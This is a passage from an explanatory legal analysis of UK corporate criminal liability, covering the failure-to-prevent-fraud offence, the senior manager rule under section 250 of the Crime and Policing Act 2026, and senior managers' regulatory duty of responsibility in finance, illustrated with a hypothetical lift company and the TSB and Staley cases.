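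Cost is a less certain excuse for having no procedures. Under the tax authority's guidance on the 2017 offences, a company may need none if the risk is extremely low and the cost is out of proportion to it, according to the Home Office's impact assessment. Miller points out that the fraud guidance does not suggest that cost could be a defence. A court could still consider it, since the Act refers to "all the circumstances".

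### Who has to prove it

The company must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. The prosecutor must prove everything else to the criminal standard, meaning that the jury must be sure. If the jurors in the lift company's trial were sure about the lie but thought the evidence on procedures was evenly balanced, they would have to convict.

Most defendants don't have to prove their defence. Someone who pleads self-defence, for example, only has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Lawyers call this an evidential burden, and call having to prove the defence a legal burden. When a statute seems to impose a legal burden on the defendant, a court asks whether Parliament intended it and whether it is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights (2 Hare Court, 2024).

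The Convention protects the presumption of innocence, and a legal burden on the defendant allows a court to convict despite real doubt about guilt. The seriousness of fraud does not answer this objection. The ALRC, Australia's law reform commission, quotes the South African judge Albie Sachs on the "paradox" that the more serious a crime is, the more the accused needs constitutional protection.

British courts have answered this objection mainly in health and safety cases. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in 2002, the Court of Appeal held that this legal burden was justified, necessary and proportionate, partly because the duties fall on people who choose to run a business or other undertaking.

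The House of Lords approved that decision in *Chargot* (2008). Lord Hope reasoned that an injury at work already shows that the employer failed to ensure safety, and that the burden on the employer must be assessed with that in mind.

In 2021, a care home company and its director tried to challenge the reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions, after a resident died from scalding in a bath. They argued that the courts should stop distinguishing between regulatory offences and "truly criminal" ones, and that modern investigators could find the facts for themselves. *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green and Moody, 2021) reports that the Court of Appeal dealt with the main issue in three paragraphs and refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had already settled the matter.

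Much of this reasoning applies to section 199. The organisation has chosen to do business, it knows its own procedures better than anyone else, and the prosecutor must first prove that the fraud occurred. The only penalty is a fine, whereas the director in the care home case faced possible imprisonment.

The comparison is imperfect because a conviction for failing to prevent fraud carries more stigma than one for many safety offences. The SFO can also compel a company to hand over documents, which weakens the argument that only the company can prove what it did. In *Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, most of the judges in the House of Lords thought that a requirement to "prove" a defence should be read as an evidential burden rather than a legal one. But that offence carried a possible life sentence for an individual, and a company facing a fine would find it much harder to persuade a court to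 read section 199 the same way.

### The six principles

Section 204 requires the government to publish guidance on prevention procedures. The Home Office published it in November 2024 and has revised it once, in October 2025, to replace the word "subsidiary" with the Act's term, "subsidiary undertaking". A court will consider whether an organisation followed the guidance, but this does not by itself decide whether the organisation has a defence.

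The guidance has six principles: top-level commitment, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication, and monitoring and review.

The risk assessment comes first in practice, since the other measures depend on it. The Home Office suggests looking for opportunities to commit fraud, motives for it, and ways people excuse it to themselves. At the lift company, sales staff have an opportunity because no one checks what they say about the engineers' qualifications. The motive is the commission, perhaps along with a sales target or a deadline. The excuse might be that every competitor exaggerates, or that the engineers will have their certificates before the work begins. The company should keep a written assessment and review it regularly, typically every year or two.

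The procedures should then be proportionate to those risks and to the company's control over the people concerned. It can supervise its own sales staff more closely than a subcontractor's. The Home Office suggests asking whether bonuses encourage fraud, whether time pressure leads people to cut corners, and whether anyone has acted on concerns raised by auditors. It recommends that people who did not write the prevention plan should test it. If the company decides not to guard against a risk, it should record the decision and the name of the person who made it.

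An organisation cannot rely solely on being regulated. The Home Office does not want organisations to duplicate existing controls, which may already prevent some frauds, but an organisation has to check that those controls address each risk it has found. A financial audit is not enough either, because auditors do not try to find every fraud.

To show top-level commitment, the board should fund fraud prevention, make sure the head of compliance can reach it directly, and be prepared to reject fraud even if this means losing business. A statement from the chief executive is not enough on its own. The guidance also warns about middle managers who ignore the official message and encourage junior staff to get round the rules. In the lift company, a sales manager who tells the team to "sort out the paperwork later" could undermine what the directors have said.

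Due diligence applies to the people who act for the organisation, including agents, contractors and the staff of businesses it buys. It may involve checking their backgrounds, adding terms to their contracts and watching for staff whose stress or workload makes fraud more likely. Communication covers training and whistleblowing. The Home Office suggests independent reporting channels, protection for people who use them, and a board member who is accountable for the system. Monitoring means looking for frauds that benefit the organisation. Many companies do not do this because their controls are designed to catch people who steal from them.

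A company's finance department has a strong reason to notice a false expense claim but much less reason to question a profitable contract. The offence is meant to give it a reason to question the contract too.

The Home Office estimated that compliance would cost organisations about £874 million over ten years, or roughly £35,000 each, with training as the largest item. It did not quantify the benefits.

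Lawyers have mixed views about the guidance. In *Failure to prevent fraud offence*, the law firm CMS praises its detail but doubts its emphasis on "culture", because sweeping claims about culture are hard to substantiate in an investigation. Miller thinks the guidance gives companies some of the tools they need, but that everything still depends on what is reasonable and proportionate.

Some industries have tried to provide more detailed guidance. UK Finance, a trade association, has written guidance for financial firms that includes cases in which it would be reasonable to have no procedures. It is also only advisory, and the Home Office's guidance takes priority if the two conflict.

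### How prosecutors judge a programme

Before bringing a charge, prosecutors consider whether a company's procedures were reasonable, so a court may never have to decide. They need a realistic prospect of conviction. *The Compliance Conundrum*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that prosecutors should not bring a case if they expect the defence to succeed.

The SFO published its own guidance on evaluating compliance programmes in November 2025. It evaluates a company's programme when deciding whether to prosecute, whether to offer a deferred prosecution agreement and on what conditions, and when considering a possible defence or a sentence. For the defence, only the procedures in place at the time of the fraud matter, but when the SFO decides whether to prosecute or settle, it also considers what the company has done since. The lift company introduced its bid check too late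 for a defence, but the check could still help the company obtain a settlement.

The SFO has no checklist that guarantees a particular result. It says a compliance programme must not be a "paper exercise". The SFO will look at how policies affect "conduct on the ground", using interviews and compulsory demands for documents if necessary. An isolated failure does not prove that a programme was ineffective. The assessment depends on whether the company had controls against people getting round its rules. For instance, it might require approval for certain decisions and regularly audit whether staff obtained it.

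In every case of failing to prevent bribery that the SFO had prosecuted or settled, the organisation had some policies, but people sidestepped them or nobody enforced them, according to A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance*. A company that buys a standard set of policies and files them away therefore probably has very little protection.

Imperfect procedures may still reduce the fine. The sentencing guideline for bribery treats a company as less culpable if it made some effort to prevent the offence, even if that effort was not enough for a defence. When the SFO published its guidance, the sentencing guideline did not yet cover failure to prevent fraud, but the SFO expected similar factors to apply.

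### The earlier offences of bribery and tax evasion

Parliament had used the same model twice before, in section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* and in sections 45 and 46 of the *Criminal Finances Act 2017*.

| Offence | Organisations covered | What the associated person does | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent bribery (2010) | Businesses of any size | Bribes someone to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the organisation | "Adequate procedures" |
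| Failure to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion (2017) | Incorporated bodies and partnerships of any size | Criminally helps someone else to evade tax, while acting for the organisation | Reasonable procedures, or reasonable to have none |
| Failure to prevent fraud (2023) | Large organisations, and subsidiaries of large parents | Commits a listed fraud intending to benefit the organisation or someone it serves | Reasonable procedures, or reasonable to have none |

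The word "adequate" caused worry because a sceptical juror might conclude that any procedures that failed to stop a bribe were inadequate by definition. "Reasonable" avoids this problem, because a precaution can be reasonable and still fail. The Home Office's impact assessment describes the reasonable standard as no more onerous than the adequate one, and the SFO says that neither term has a formal definition beyond the official guidance. The clearer difference is that a company charged under the *Bribery Act 2010* cannot argue that it was reasonable to have no procedures.

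The bribery offence also covers more conduct abroad. A British company can be guilty because of a bribe paid entirely abroad, and so can a foreign company that carries on part of its business in the UK. The government chose a narrower rule for fraud to reduce the burden on organisations. The fraud offence is broader for subsidiaries, however, because they are automatically associated persons. Under the bribery offence, they are associated persons only if they perform services for the parent.

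The tax offences in Part 3 of the 2017 Act, *Corporate offences of failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion*, do not require any intention to benefit the organisation. If a bank's adviser takes a private payment to help a customer hide income from the tax authorities, the bank can be guilty even if the adviser did not intend the bank to benefit. However, the prosecutor must prove both that the customer criminally evaded tax and that the adviser criminally helped.

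## When does a senior manager's crime become the company's own?

Under the senior manager rule, if a senior manager commits a crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company is guilty of the same crime, regardless of what its directors knew or how good its procedures were. By contrast, a company that fails to prevent a fraud is guilty of a separate offence rather than the fraud itself.

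Parliament introduced the rule in section 196 of the 2023 Act, which applied from 26 December 2023 to a list of economic crimes that included fraud, bribery and money laundering. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced it with much the same wording but no list, so the rule now covers every offence in UK law. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, by the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, puts the number of offences at more than 10,000. Section 250 applies only to conduct after it came into force, so section 196 should still govern economic crimes that managers committed between the two dates.

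The identification doctrine still applies alongside the new rule, but prosecutors need it less. *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance shared by the Crown Prosecution Service and the SFO, says prosecutors should generally prefer the statutory routes because their tests are clearer.

The rule would probably have changed the Barclays case. The chief executive and the finance director were clearly senior managers. The SFO would have had to prove that they committed fraud while doing the kind of work the bank employed them to do, such as negotiating with investors, but not that they had complete autonomy over the fundraisings. Their deception of the board, which helped the bank in 2018, would probably not have mattered.

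### Who counts as a senior manager?

A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in either deciding how all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are managed or organised, or actually managing or organising them.

The official notes to the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* say that a person's title, pay, qualifications and employment status make no difference to whether they count as a senior manager. The definition includes people in strategic or compliance roles as well as those in the direct chain of management, and is expected to cover finance chiefs and people with significant roles in human resources. Whether a part of the business is "substantial" depends on how important it is to the whole.

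The courts used to be much stricter about whose crimes counted as the company's. In a 1972 corruption case, the Court of Appeal quashed a company's conviction even though its managing director, its technical director and the manager of its housing division had all been involved. In *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the legal scholar Jeremy Horder (2025) thinks all three would probably count as senior managers today.

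Below that level the definition is hard to apply, and no criminal court has yet had to interpret it. Three more people at the lift company, which has a turnover of £41 million, illustrate the difficulty.

The regional manager for the north runs a third of the maintenance contracts but has no say in the company's strategy. She probably meets the second part of the definition. Slaughter and May and Shoosmiths' *Corporate liability expanding accountability* both include regional managers among possible senior managers. Her position would be much less clear if the company had forty regions. The Law Commission thought that the manager of one store in a chain would usually fall outside the definition, while the senior managers of each newspaper in a company that published two would fall inside it. Horder asks what would happen if the company owned a string of local papers, each with an editor doing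 the same job. Under the Act's wording, each editor's part seems to become less substantial as the company grows, so size still gives a company some protection.

The project lead is in charge of the £2.4 million hospital contract. Slaughter and May thinks senior project managers may count as senior managers, but a single contract of this size looks more like one store in a chain than a substantial part of the company's business. The prosecutor would have a better argument if the company had moved half its engineers to the hospital and was relying on the contract to enter a new market.

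The head of research, who has no budget or staff, studies how lift cables wear, and the company bases its inspection schedule on her findings. She does not manage anything, so the second part of the definition probably doesn't apply. The first part might, because inspecting lifts is a large part of what the company does, and this part requires a significant role in making decisions but not the final say. If the operations director treats her reports as one opinion among several, she is probably only an adviser.

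English judges may narrow the definition. Horder reports that Canadian courts, applying the legislation on which the British rule is based, seem in practice to have limited it to people who set strategy. The same limit in England would exclude the regional manager, but it would also leave the second part of the British definition with very little effect.

### Actual or apparent authority

A senior manager's crime counts as the company's only if it falls within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to the official notes, it is enough that the act was of a type that the manager was authorised to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do. If the company had to authorise the crime itself, the rule would hardly ever apply. The notes give the example of a chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances. The company is guilty because making statements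 about its finances is part of the officer's job.

The terms "actual authority" and "apparent authority" come from the civil law of agency, which decides when a company is bound by what its agents do. Actual authority is what the company has given the agent, and apparent authority is what the agent appears to outsiders to have. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead*, Lord Denning gave the example of a managing director whose board has told him not to order goods worth more than £500 without its approval. If he places such an order anyway, the company is still bound to a supplier who did not know about the limit.

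This is a sensible way to protect suppliers. But in *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, written before the Bill became law, Horder asks what an outsider's expectations have to do with whether a company has committed a crime. Suppose the lift company allows its regional manager to sign bids only up to £500,000, and she lies in the £2.4 million bid to the hospital. A court that applied the civil rule strictly might find the company guilty if the hospital did not know about the limit and innocent if it did. Her lie and the company's conduct would be the same in both cases. Slaughter and May also warns that criminal courts may not adopt the civil meaning, because criminal and civil law may have very different reasons for holding a company liable.

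Asking what type of act the manager performed avoids this problem but creates another, because the same act can be described in several ways. Horder imagines a doctor who is also the senior practice manager of a private clinic and sexually assaults patients while pretending to examine them. He has authority to examine patients but not to assault them, and the official notes give no guidance on which description a court should use.

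The two approaches can also give different answers when managers act purely for themselves. Under agency law, according to Horder, an agent who abuses a power only for their own benefit may have no authority to do so, even if the company allows that type of act. A finance manager who transfers the company's money to his own account might therefore fall outside the rule, but he might fall within it under the official notes' approach because transferring money is his job.

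A manager can probably break company rules and still be acting within their authority. In its briefing *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law firm O'Melveny interprets the law as covering acts that breach internal policies, as long as the manager appears to be acting in their role.

### What the prosecutor must still prove about the manager

The rule makes more people's crimes count as the company's, but it does not make those crimes easier to prove. Because the senior manager must commit the offence, the prosecutor has to prove every element of it against that person, including the mental element, which in a fraud case means the manager's own knowledge and dishonesty. The prosecutor does not have to charge the manager. McNeill explains in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* that under the identification doctrine, also, the prosecution has nothing more to prove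 against the company once it has proved the individual's guilt.

The sales employee who lied about the engineers' certificates was not a senior manager, so section 250 does not make the lift company guilty of her fraud. The result would be the same if the regional manager had signed the bid believing it was true, because a court cannot combine the employee's knowledge with the manager's signature. But if the regional manager had known that 22 of the 60 engineers were not certified and had told the employee to write that all of them were, both the manager and the company would be guilty of fraud.

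Section 250 makes a company guilty of a crime committed by its senior manager. It does not make managers guilty of their company's crimes or require them to supervise anyone, and a manager who knows nothing about a fraud in their department is not guilty under it. The rule is easy to misread because approved senior managers in finance do have personal duties under a separate regime. Some other statutes also make company officers guilty of an offence by the company if they consented to it or connived at it, or in some cases if it resulted from their neglect. The Crown Prosecution Service says these provisions are most common in regulatory and administrative law.

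### Crimes that do not require dishonesty

The extension to all offences may help a prosecutor who cannot prove that a manager was dishonest, because many offences require only recklessness or some other lesser fault. If a statute makes it a crime to recklessly give a regulator false information, for example, a senior manager who does so within their authority now makes the company guilty too. The law firm Clifford Chance expects the change to bring to the criminal courts some matters that regulators would otherwise have handled. It suggests that specialist bodies, such as the Environment Agency, may use the rule. The change matters less for offences that require no guilty mind, since companies were often liable for those already.

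Taken literally, section 250 also has some absurd results. Horder gives the example of a senior manager who breaks the speed limit to reach a meeting that the directors have told him not to miss. In another example, an already married manager marries a business rival to unite their firms, which might make the company guilty of bigamy. Some older limits may prevent such results. Prosecutors can charge a company only with an offence punishable by a fine, which rules out murder. McNeill also points out that courts have repeatedly held that only human beings can commit offences such as dangerous driving. These limits may not all survive, because section 250 contains no exceptions for them. Horder had called for amendments, but Parliament passed the clause unchanged.

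### Differences from failing to prevent fraud

| | Failing to prevent fraud | Senior manager rule |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Large organisations, and subsidiaries of large parents | Companies and partnerships of any size |
| Whose crime counts | Any associated person's | A senior manager's |
| Crimes covered | Listed frauds | Any UK offence |
| Intention to benefit the organisation or someone it serves | Required | Not required |
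| Reasonable procedures | A defence | No defence |
| What the organisation is guilty of | Failing to prevent fraud | The manager's offence |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Possible | Possible only for certain offences, mostly economic crimes |

If a senior manager at a large company commits fraud to benefit the company, prosecutors can rely on both the senior manager rule and the offence of failing to prevent fraud. Clifford Chance thinks the senior manager rule will often be the easier way to convict the company, because the prosecutor does not have to prove an intended benefit. If it is unclear whether the manager was senior enough, though, failing to prevent fraud may be the safer charge.

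Small firms may be worse off than large ones. A firm with 40 staff is usually too small to commit the failure-to-prevent offence, but if its sales director lies to a customer, the firm may be guilty of fraud and cannot rely on its procedures as a defence. Horder expects prosecutors who have trouble proving fraud by a large firm to charge it with failing to prevent fraud instead, which gives the firm a chance to defend its procedures. He thinks applying the failure-to-prevent offence to firms of every size would have been simpler and fairer.

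A company can settle a case of fraud, bribery or money laundering through a deferred prosecution agreement. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) noted in August 2026 that the government had not yet changed the rules on these agreements to match the wider range of crimes. For most other offences, prosecutors must therefore either take the company to court or drop the case. Slaughter and May thinks this may make some prosecutors more cautious. Reporting themselves is also riskier for companies, since they may disclose an offence they cannot settle.

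### Conduct abroad

Some UK offences apply to British citizens anywhere in the world. Without a limit, a foreign company with no connection to the UK could be guilty of a UK offence simply because one of its managers had a British passport.

Section 250 prevents this with an exception for crimes that take place wholly abroad. The company is then guilty only if it would have committed the offence by doing the same acts itself in the same place. For example, if a British manager of a Brazilian company pays a bribe in Brazil, the manager may be guilty under UK law because of their citizenship, but the company is not guilty if that is the only link to the UK.

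The exception does not apply if any part of the offence took place in the UK. It also gives British companies little protection, because offences such as bribery can apply to them wherever they act, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out.

### Companies that are victims or have good controls

The rule does not require the senior manager to intend to benefit the company, so a company could be guilty of a crime against itself. If a finance director diverts the company's money into a private account, the company has lost the money and may also have committed fraud, depending on how the courts interpret "authority".

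A company may also be guilty despite having done everything it reasonably could to prevent the crime. Horder imagines a manager who pays bribes to win business just after the board has reminded all managers of its zero-tolerance policy. He argues that it seems unfair to call the company corrupt when its most senior people have sincerely rejected corruption. He also thinks the rule gives companies a perverse incentive to cover up senior managers' crimes, because exposing the manager would also expose the company.

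McNeill agrees that the rule can be unfair but doubts that a defence would help much in practice, because a company would seldom persuade a court that its procedures were reasonable when one of its own senior managers had broken the law. This argument is convincing for a chief executive who can override any control, but less so for a regional manager who forges documents to get past an independent check. Watson Farley & Williams' *Corporate Crime* (2026), another law firm's briefing, advises companies to make sure that no single senior manager can make them commit an offence.

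The main protection for a company with good controls is the prosecutor's discretion. Prosecutors must consider both whether they have enough evidence and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, it counts against prosecution if the company has an effective compliance programme, if it reported the crime itself, or if the crime was an isolated act, for example by a "rogue director". An ineffective programme, earlier warnings and a history of similar conduct count in favour of prosecution.

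These factors make prosecutors unlikely to charge a company robbed by its own finance director, but they do not give the company a defence. The guidance says that a prosecution will usually go ahead unless the factors against it clearly outweigh those in favour. In court, a jury that is sure of the manager's guilt, seniority and authority must convict the company, however good its controls were. Slaughter and May finds "limited comfort" in this arrangement and expects campaign groups to press prosecutors to test how far the rule goes.

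### The American rule

American federal law has attributed employees' crimes to companies since the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v US* in 1909. The rule covers employees and agents of any rank, so prosecutors do not have to show that the offender was a senior manager. The employee must have acted within the scope of their employment and intended to benefit the company. Slaughter and May describes this intention as an important part of the case for holding the company responsible.

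The American rule therefore covers crimes by more people than the British one, but unlike the British rule, it requires that they meant to benefit the company. If the lift company and its hospital customer were American, the sales employee's lie could make the company guilty of her crime, because she meant to win it a contract. A finance director's theft from the company would not make it guilty.

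France also requires the offender to have acted on the company's behalf. It extended corporate liability to all offences in 2004, and Horder reports that recorded convictions of companies rose from 200 in 2000 to 5,000 in 2015. This suggests that a wider rule can lead to more convictions, although it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase was due to the change in the law.

For deliberate crimes, Horder would require that the manager intended to benefit the company. Horder would not require this for offences of negligence or offences that need no guilty mind, because people do not usually commit those to achieve anything. This requirement would protect a company whose manager stole from it. It would not help the company with the zero-tolerance policy, because the manager paid the bribes to win it business. American law does not excuse that company either. In *United States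 v Hilton Hotels Corp* in 1972, a federal appeals court held that a company can be guilty even if the employee acted against its policy or instructions.

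## What does the duty of reasonable steps demand of senior managers in finance?

The duty of responsibility in finance requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area, which the senior manager rule in criminal law does not do. Failing to take those steps is regulatory misconduct rather than a crime, and a regulator can fine managers personally for it even if nobody at the firm meant to do anything wrong.

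The duty is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which two regulators run. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

### The inquiry into banking standards

In July 2012, weeks after Barclays paid penalties for trying to manipulate LIBOR, Parliament set up a commission of MPs and peers, chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, to examine standards in banking. Its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), said that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming not to know what their staff did or by pointing to a collective decision.

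Regulators already vetted people for senior posts and could penalise them for poor supervision, but such penalties were hard to defend. In April 2012 a tribunal overturned a £100,000 fine on John Pottage, who ran the British wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS. The business had serious weaknesses in its controls. Pottage had dealt with problems as they came up and ordered a full review in 2007. The regulator argued that he should have ordered it sooner, but the tribunal was not persuaded that waiting had been unreasonable.

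The commission wanted banks to assign each important responsibility to a named person, who would have to justify their conduct if something went wrong. Parliament adopted much of this in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The Act also made it a crime for a senior manager to make a decision that causes a bank to fail, but a prosecutor must prove that the manager knew of the risk and behaved far worse than could reasonably be expected.

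The regime began with banks in March 2016. It covered most regulated firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

### Who answers for what

A firm currently needs the regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a post they have designated as a senior management function. For banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) lists functions such as chief executive, chief finance officer, head of internal audit, and chair of the board and of its main committees. The head of a business area also needs approval if the area has assets of at least £10 billion and brings in more than 20% of the bank's revenue.

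Each approved senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The PRA suggests up to 300 words for each responsibility and objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions. A bank must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together, who reports to whom, which decisions the board keeps for itself, and why any responsibility is shared.

If two people of equal rank run a division together, both answer for all of it, even if one concentrates on shares and the other on bonds. If one reports to the other, only the more senior of them can hold the senior management function. In *Tesco v Nattrass*, four layers of management between the board and the store helped the company avoid conviction. Under the senior managers regime, the regulators want to know in advance which senior person answers for each activity, however many people work below them.

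Conduct rules apply to almost everyone in a regulated firm except support staff such as caterers. They require people to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control and within the rules, delegate only to suitable people and supervise them, and tell regulators anything that regulators would reasonably expect to know.

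The certification part of the regime covers staff below this level whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm itself must check every year that they are fit for their jobs.

### The three parts of the test

The duty of responsibility is in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, headed *Misconduct*, for cases brought by the FCA. Section 66B contains the same test for the PRA. Once the regulator has shown that someone was an approved senior manager at the time, it has three things to prove:

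1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or to stop it continuing.

None of these requires intent, knowledge or dishonesty on anyone's part. The other two grounds for finding misconduct in sections 66A and 66B differ in this respect.

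| Ground | Who can be guilty | What the regulator must show about the person's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a conduct rule | Approved people, employees and directors | Depends on the rule: carelessness can be enough for some, while a lack of integrity usually involves dishonesty or recklessness |
| Being "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach | Approved people, employees and directors | Knowledge of the facts that made up the breach |
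| Duty of responsibility | Approved senior managers | Nothing |

Suppose a bank advertises that an investment fund would have lost only 6% in the 2008 crash. The analyst who calculated this accidentally left October 2008 out of his spreadsheet, and the correct figure is 19%. The analyst, the marketing team and the head of investments all believe the advertisement.

The bank believed its advertising, so there is no underlying fraud, and neither the failure-to-prevent offence nor the senior manager rule helps a prosecutor. But the bank has broken the FCA's rules, which require investment advertising to be fair, clear and not misleading, whatever the advertiser believed. If the head of investments is an approved senior manager and her statement of responsibilities covers the fund's marketing, the only remaining issue is what she did to prevent the error.

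If she had arranged for someone independent to recalculate the figures, and that person also missed the gap, she has a good answer. Suppose instead that a colleague in the risk department had told her that a similar fund lost 20% in 2008. With the launch a week away, she decided that the other fund must have been badly run and asked no more questions. If she sincerely believed this, she has a defence to fraud, but the FCA could still penalise her because a reasonable person in her job would have had the figure checked. This is the first rule described so far that can apply to motivated reasoning without proof that the person had doubts.

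### The need for a rule and a breach

The duty of reasonable steps depends on other rules. If the law did not require fund advertisements to be accurate, the head of investments could not be penalised under the duty for failing to keep them accurate. The duty cannot simply be transferred to an industry that has no rulebook, because there would be no breach by the firm for a manager to prevent.

The need to show that the firm breached a "relevant requirement" is less of an obstacle in finance than it sounds. The term includes anything imposed by or under the 2000 Act, including the regulators' rulebooks. Some of those rules are very broad, such as the FCA's principle that a firm must take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly. According to the PRA, the breach does not have to be serious, although a regulator must be satisfied that disciplinary action is appropriate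 in all the circumstances. Sections 66A and 66B do not require the regulator to penalise the firm first.

Luck also plays a part, because the duty of responsibility requires a breach. If the head of investments had ignored her colleague's warning and the 6% figure had turned out to be right, the advertisement would have broken no rule and she would not have breached the duty. The FCA could still argue that she broke a conduct rule by failing to take due care, but without a misleading advertisement it would have much less reason to investigate her.

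### What counts as reasonable

The PRA compares what the manager did with what it thinks a manager in that position could reasonably have done at the time. It says it does not intend to judge with hindsight. It considers the size and complexity of the firm, the manager's expertise, the other options they had, how quickly they could have acted, and how long they had been in the job.

It also considers what the manager knew or *ought* to have known. *Augunas* established that showing what someone ought to have known is not enough for fraud, but under the duty of responsibility, a manager who never learned of a problem may still have to explain why not.

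The steps that may count in a manager's favour include:

- reviewing the business area on taking it over
- obtaining regular information about it and questioning that information critically
- following up concerns with the staff or committees concerned
- getting expert advice, from inside or outside the firm
- giving control functions enough people and money
- responding to a breach once it is discovered.

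Managers can delegate, provided they choose suitable people and monitor them. They can also take part in collective decisions, but each remains accountable for their own contribution.

The PRA offers no "safe harbours", meaning steps that would guarantee a manager protection. This lets it take account of the differences between a chief executive and a new head of operations, but it leaves managers unsure how much they must do. Regulators also face calls to give clearer guidance to managers who rely on AI systems.

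The evidence may include minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts. The duty therefore gives managers a reason to keep records, which fraud law does not. A manager's best defence may be a note that they doubted a figure, had it checked and received a satisfactory answer, though a note of a doubt that nobody pursued would count against them. The risk is that managers will produce paperwork to protect themselves without supervising any better.

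A manager who breaches the duty can be publicly reprimanded or fined, or have their approval suspended or restricted. The FCA's rules forbid firms from paying its fines for their staff, so the cost does not fall on shareholders, unlike the cost of a fine for failing to prevent fraud. A manager who disputes the decision can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that decides it afresh.

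### The presumption of guilt that Parliament dropped

The duty was originally much harsher. Under *Conduct of persons working in financial services sector*, the part of the 2013 Act that created sections 66A and 66B, a senior manager was guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a requirement in their area, unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The regulator had to prove only that the breach had occurred and that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned.

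The head of investments at the bank with the misleading advertisement would have been presumed guilty. If the emails from that period had been lost and nobody could establish whether she had asked for a check, she would have lost the case, whereas she would win it under the present law.

In October 2015, before the duty had taken effect, the Treasury announced that it would drop the presumption. It planned to extend the regime from banks to the whole financial industry, and argued that reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for the many small firms this would bring in. Lawyers had also questioned whether the presumption was compatible with the right to a fair hearing. Labour opposed the change. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said it made little difference to the substance of the regime because managers still had to take the same steps.

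The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 removed the presumption and required the regulator to prove that a manager had failed to take reasonable steps. The official notes to section 66A show that this change took effect on 10 May 2016, the day the section came fully into force, so no manager ever had to rebut the presumption.

Bailey's argument is right about what managers must do but less convincing about what happens when there is little evidence. Senior managers usually know more than a regulator about what they did and why, although regulators can demand documents and interview them. A company accused of failing to prevent fraud has to prove its own defence, but a senior manager does not. This difference is defensible because a personal penalty can end someone's career, while a company can usually survive a fine.

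### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

When the Spanish bank Sabadell bought the British bank TSB in 2015, TSB was still renting computer systems from Lloyds, its former owner. TSB then arranged to move its customers to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology company, Sabis, would build and run with dozens of subcontractors. The data transferred successfully over a weekend in April 2018, but the platform failed, and customers had trouble with online, telephone and branch banking. TSB did not return to normal until December.

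In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. TSB had also paid customers £32.7 million in compensation.

The following April the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600, but he received a 30% discount for settling. Abarca had been an approved senior manager, and his responsibilities included TSB's arrangements with Sabis.

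The PRA made two main criticisms of Abarca in its final notice. He had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing whether Sabis could do the work, even after delays forced the bank to revise its timetable. He had also accepted too easily Sabis's written confirmation that it was ready, when the PRA thought he should have looked into the basis for it. That confirmation relied partly on assurances from subcontractors, some of which described work they expected to finish rather than work they had finished.

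The PRA did not accuse Abarca of dishonesty. He seems to have believed that the platform would work, but on too little evidence. Like the directors in *Derry v Peek*, who took official consent for granted, he relied on something that had not happened yet. The directors defeated a claim of fraud because their belief was honest, but honest belief did not answer the charge that Abarca had done too little checking.

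The PRA found that Abarca had broken the conduct rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. It did not rely on the duty of responsibility in section 66B(5), although lawyers often cite the case as an example of that duty. The two tests overlap so much that the result would probably have been the same under section 66B(5). Abarca settled, so no tribunal considered whether the PRA had expected too much of him.

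### Jes Staley and the letter to the FCA

The case of Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021, was about a misleading statement. In August 2019, after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was arrested, the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself about Staley's relationship with him. In a letter that October, Barclays told the FCA that Staley had confirmed he did not have a close relationship with Epstein, and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank.

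Other people drafted the letter and the bank's chairman sent it, but Staley read and approved it. Emails later showed that he had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two men had also been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

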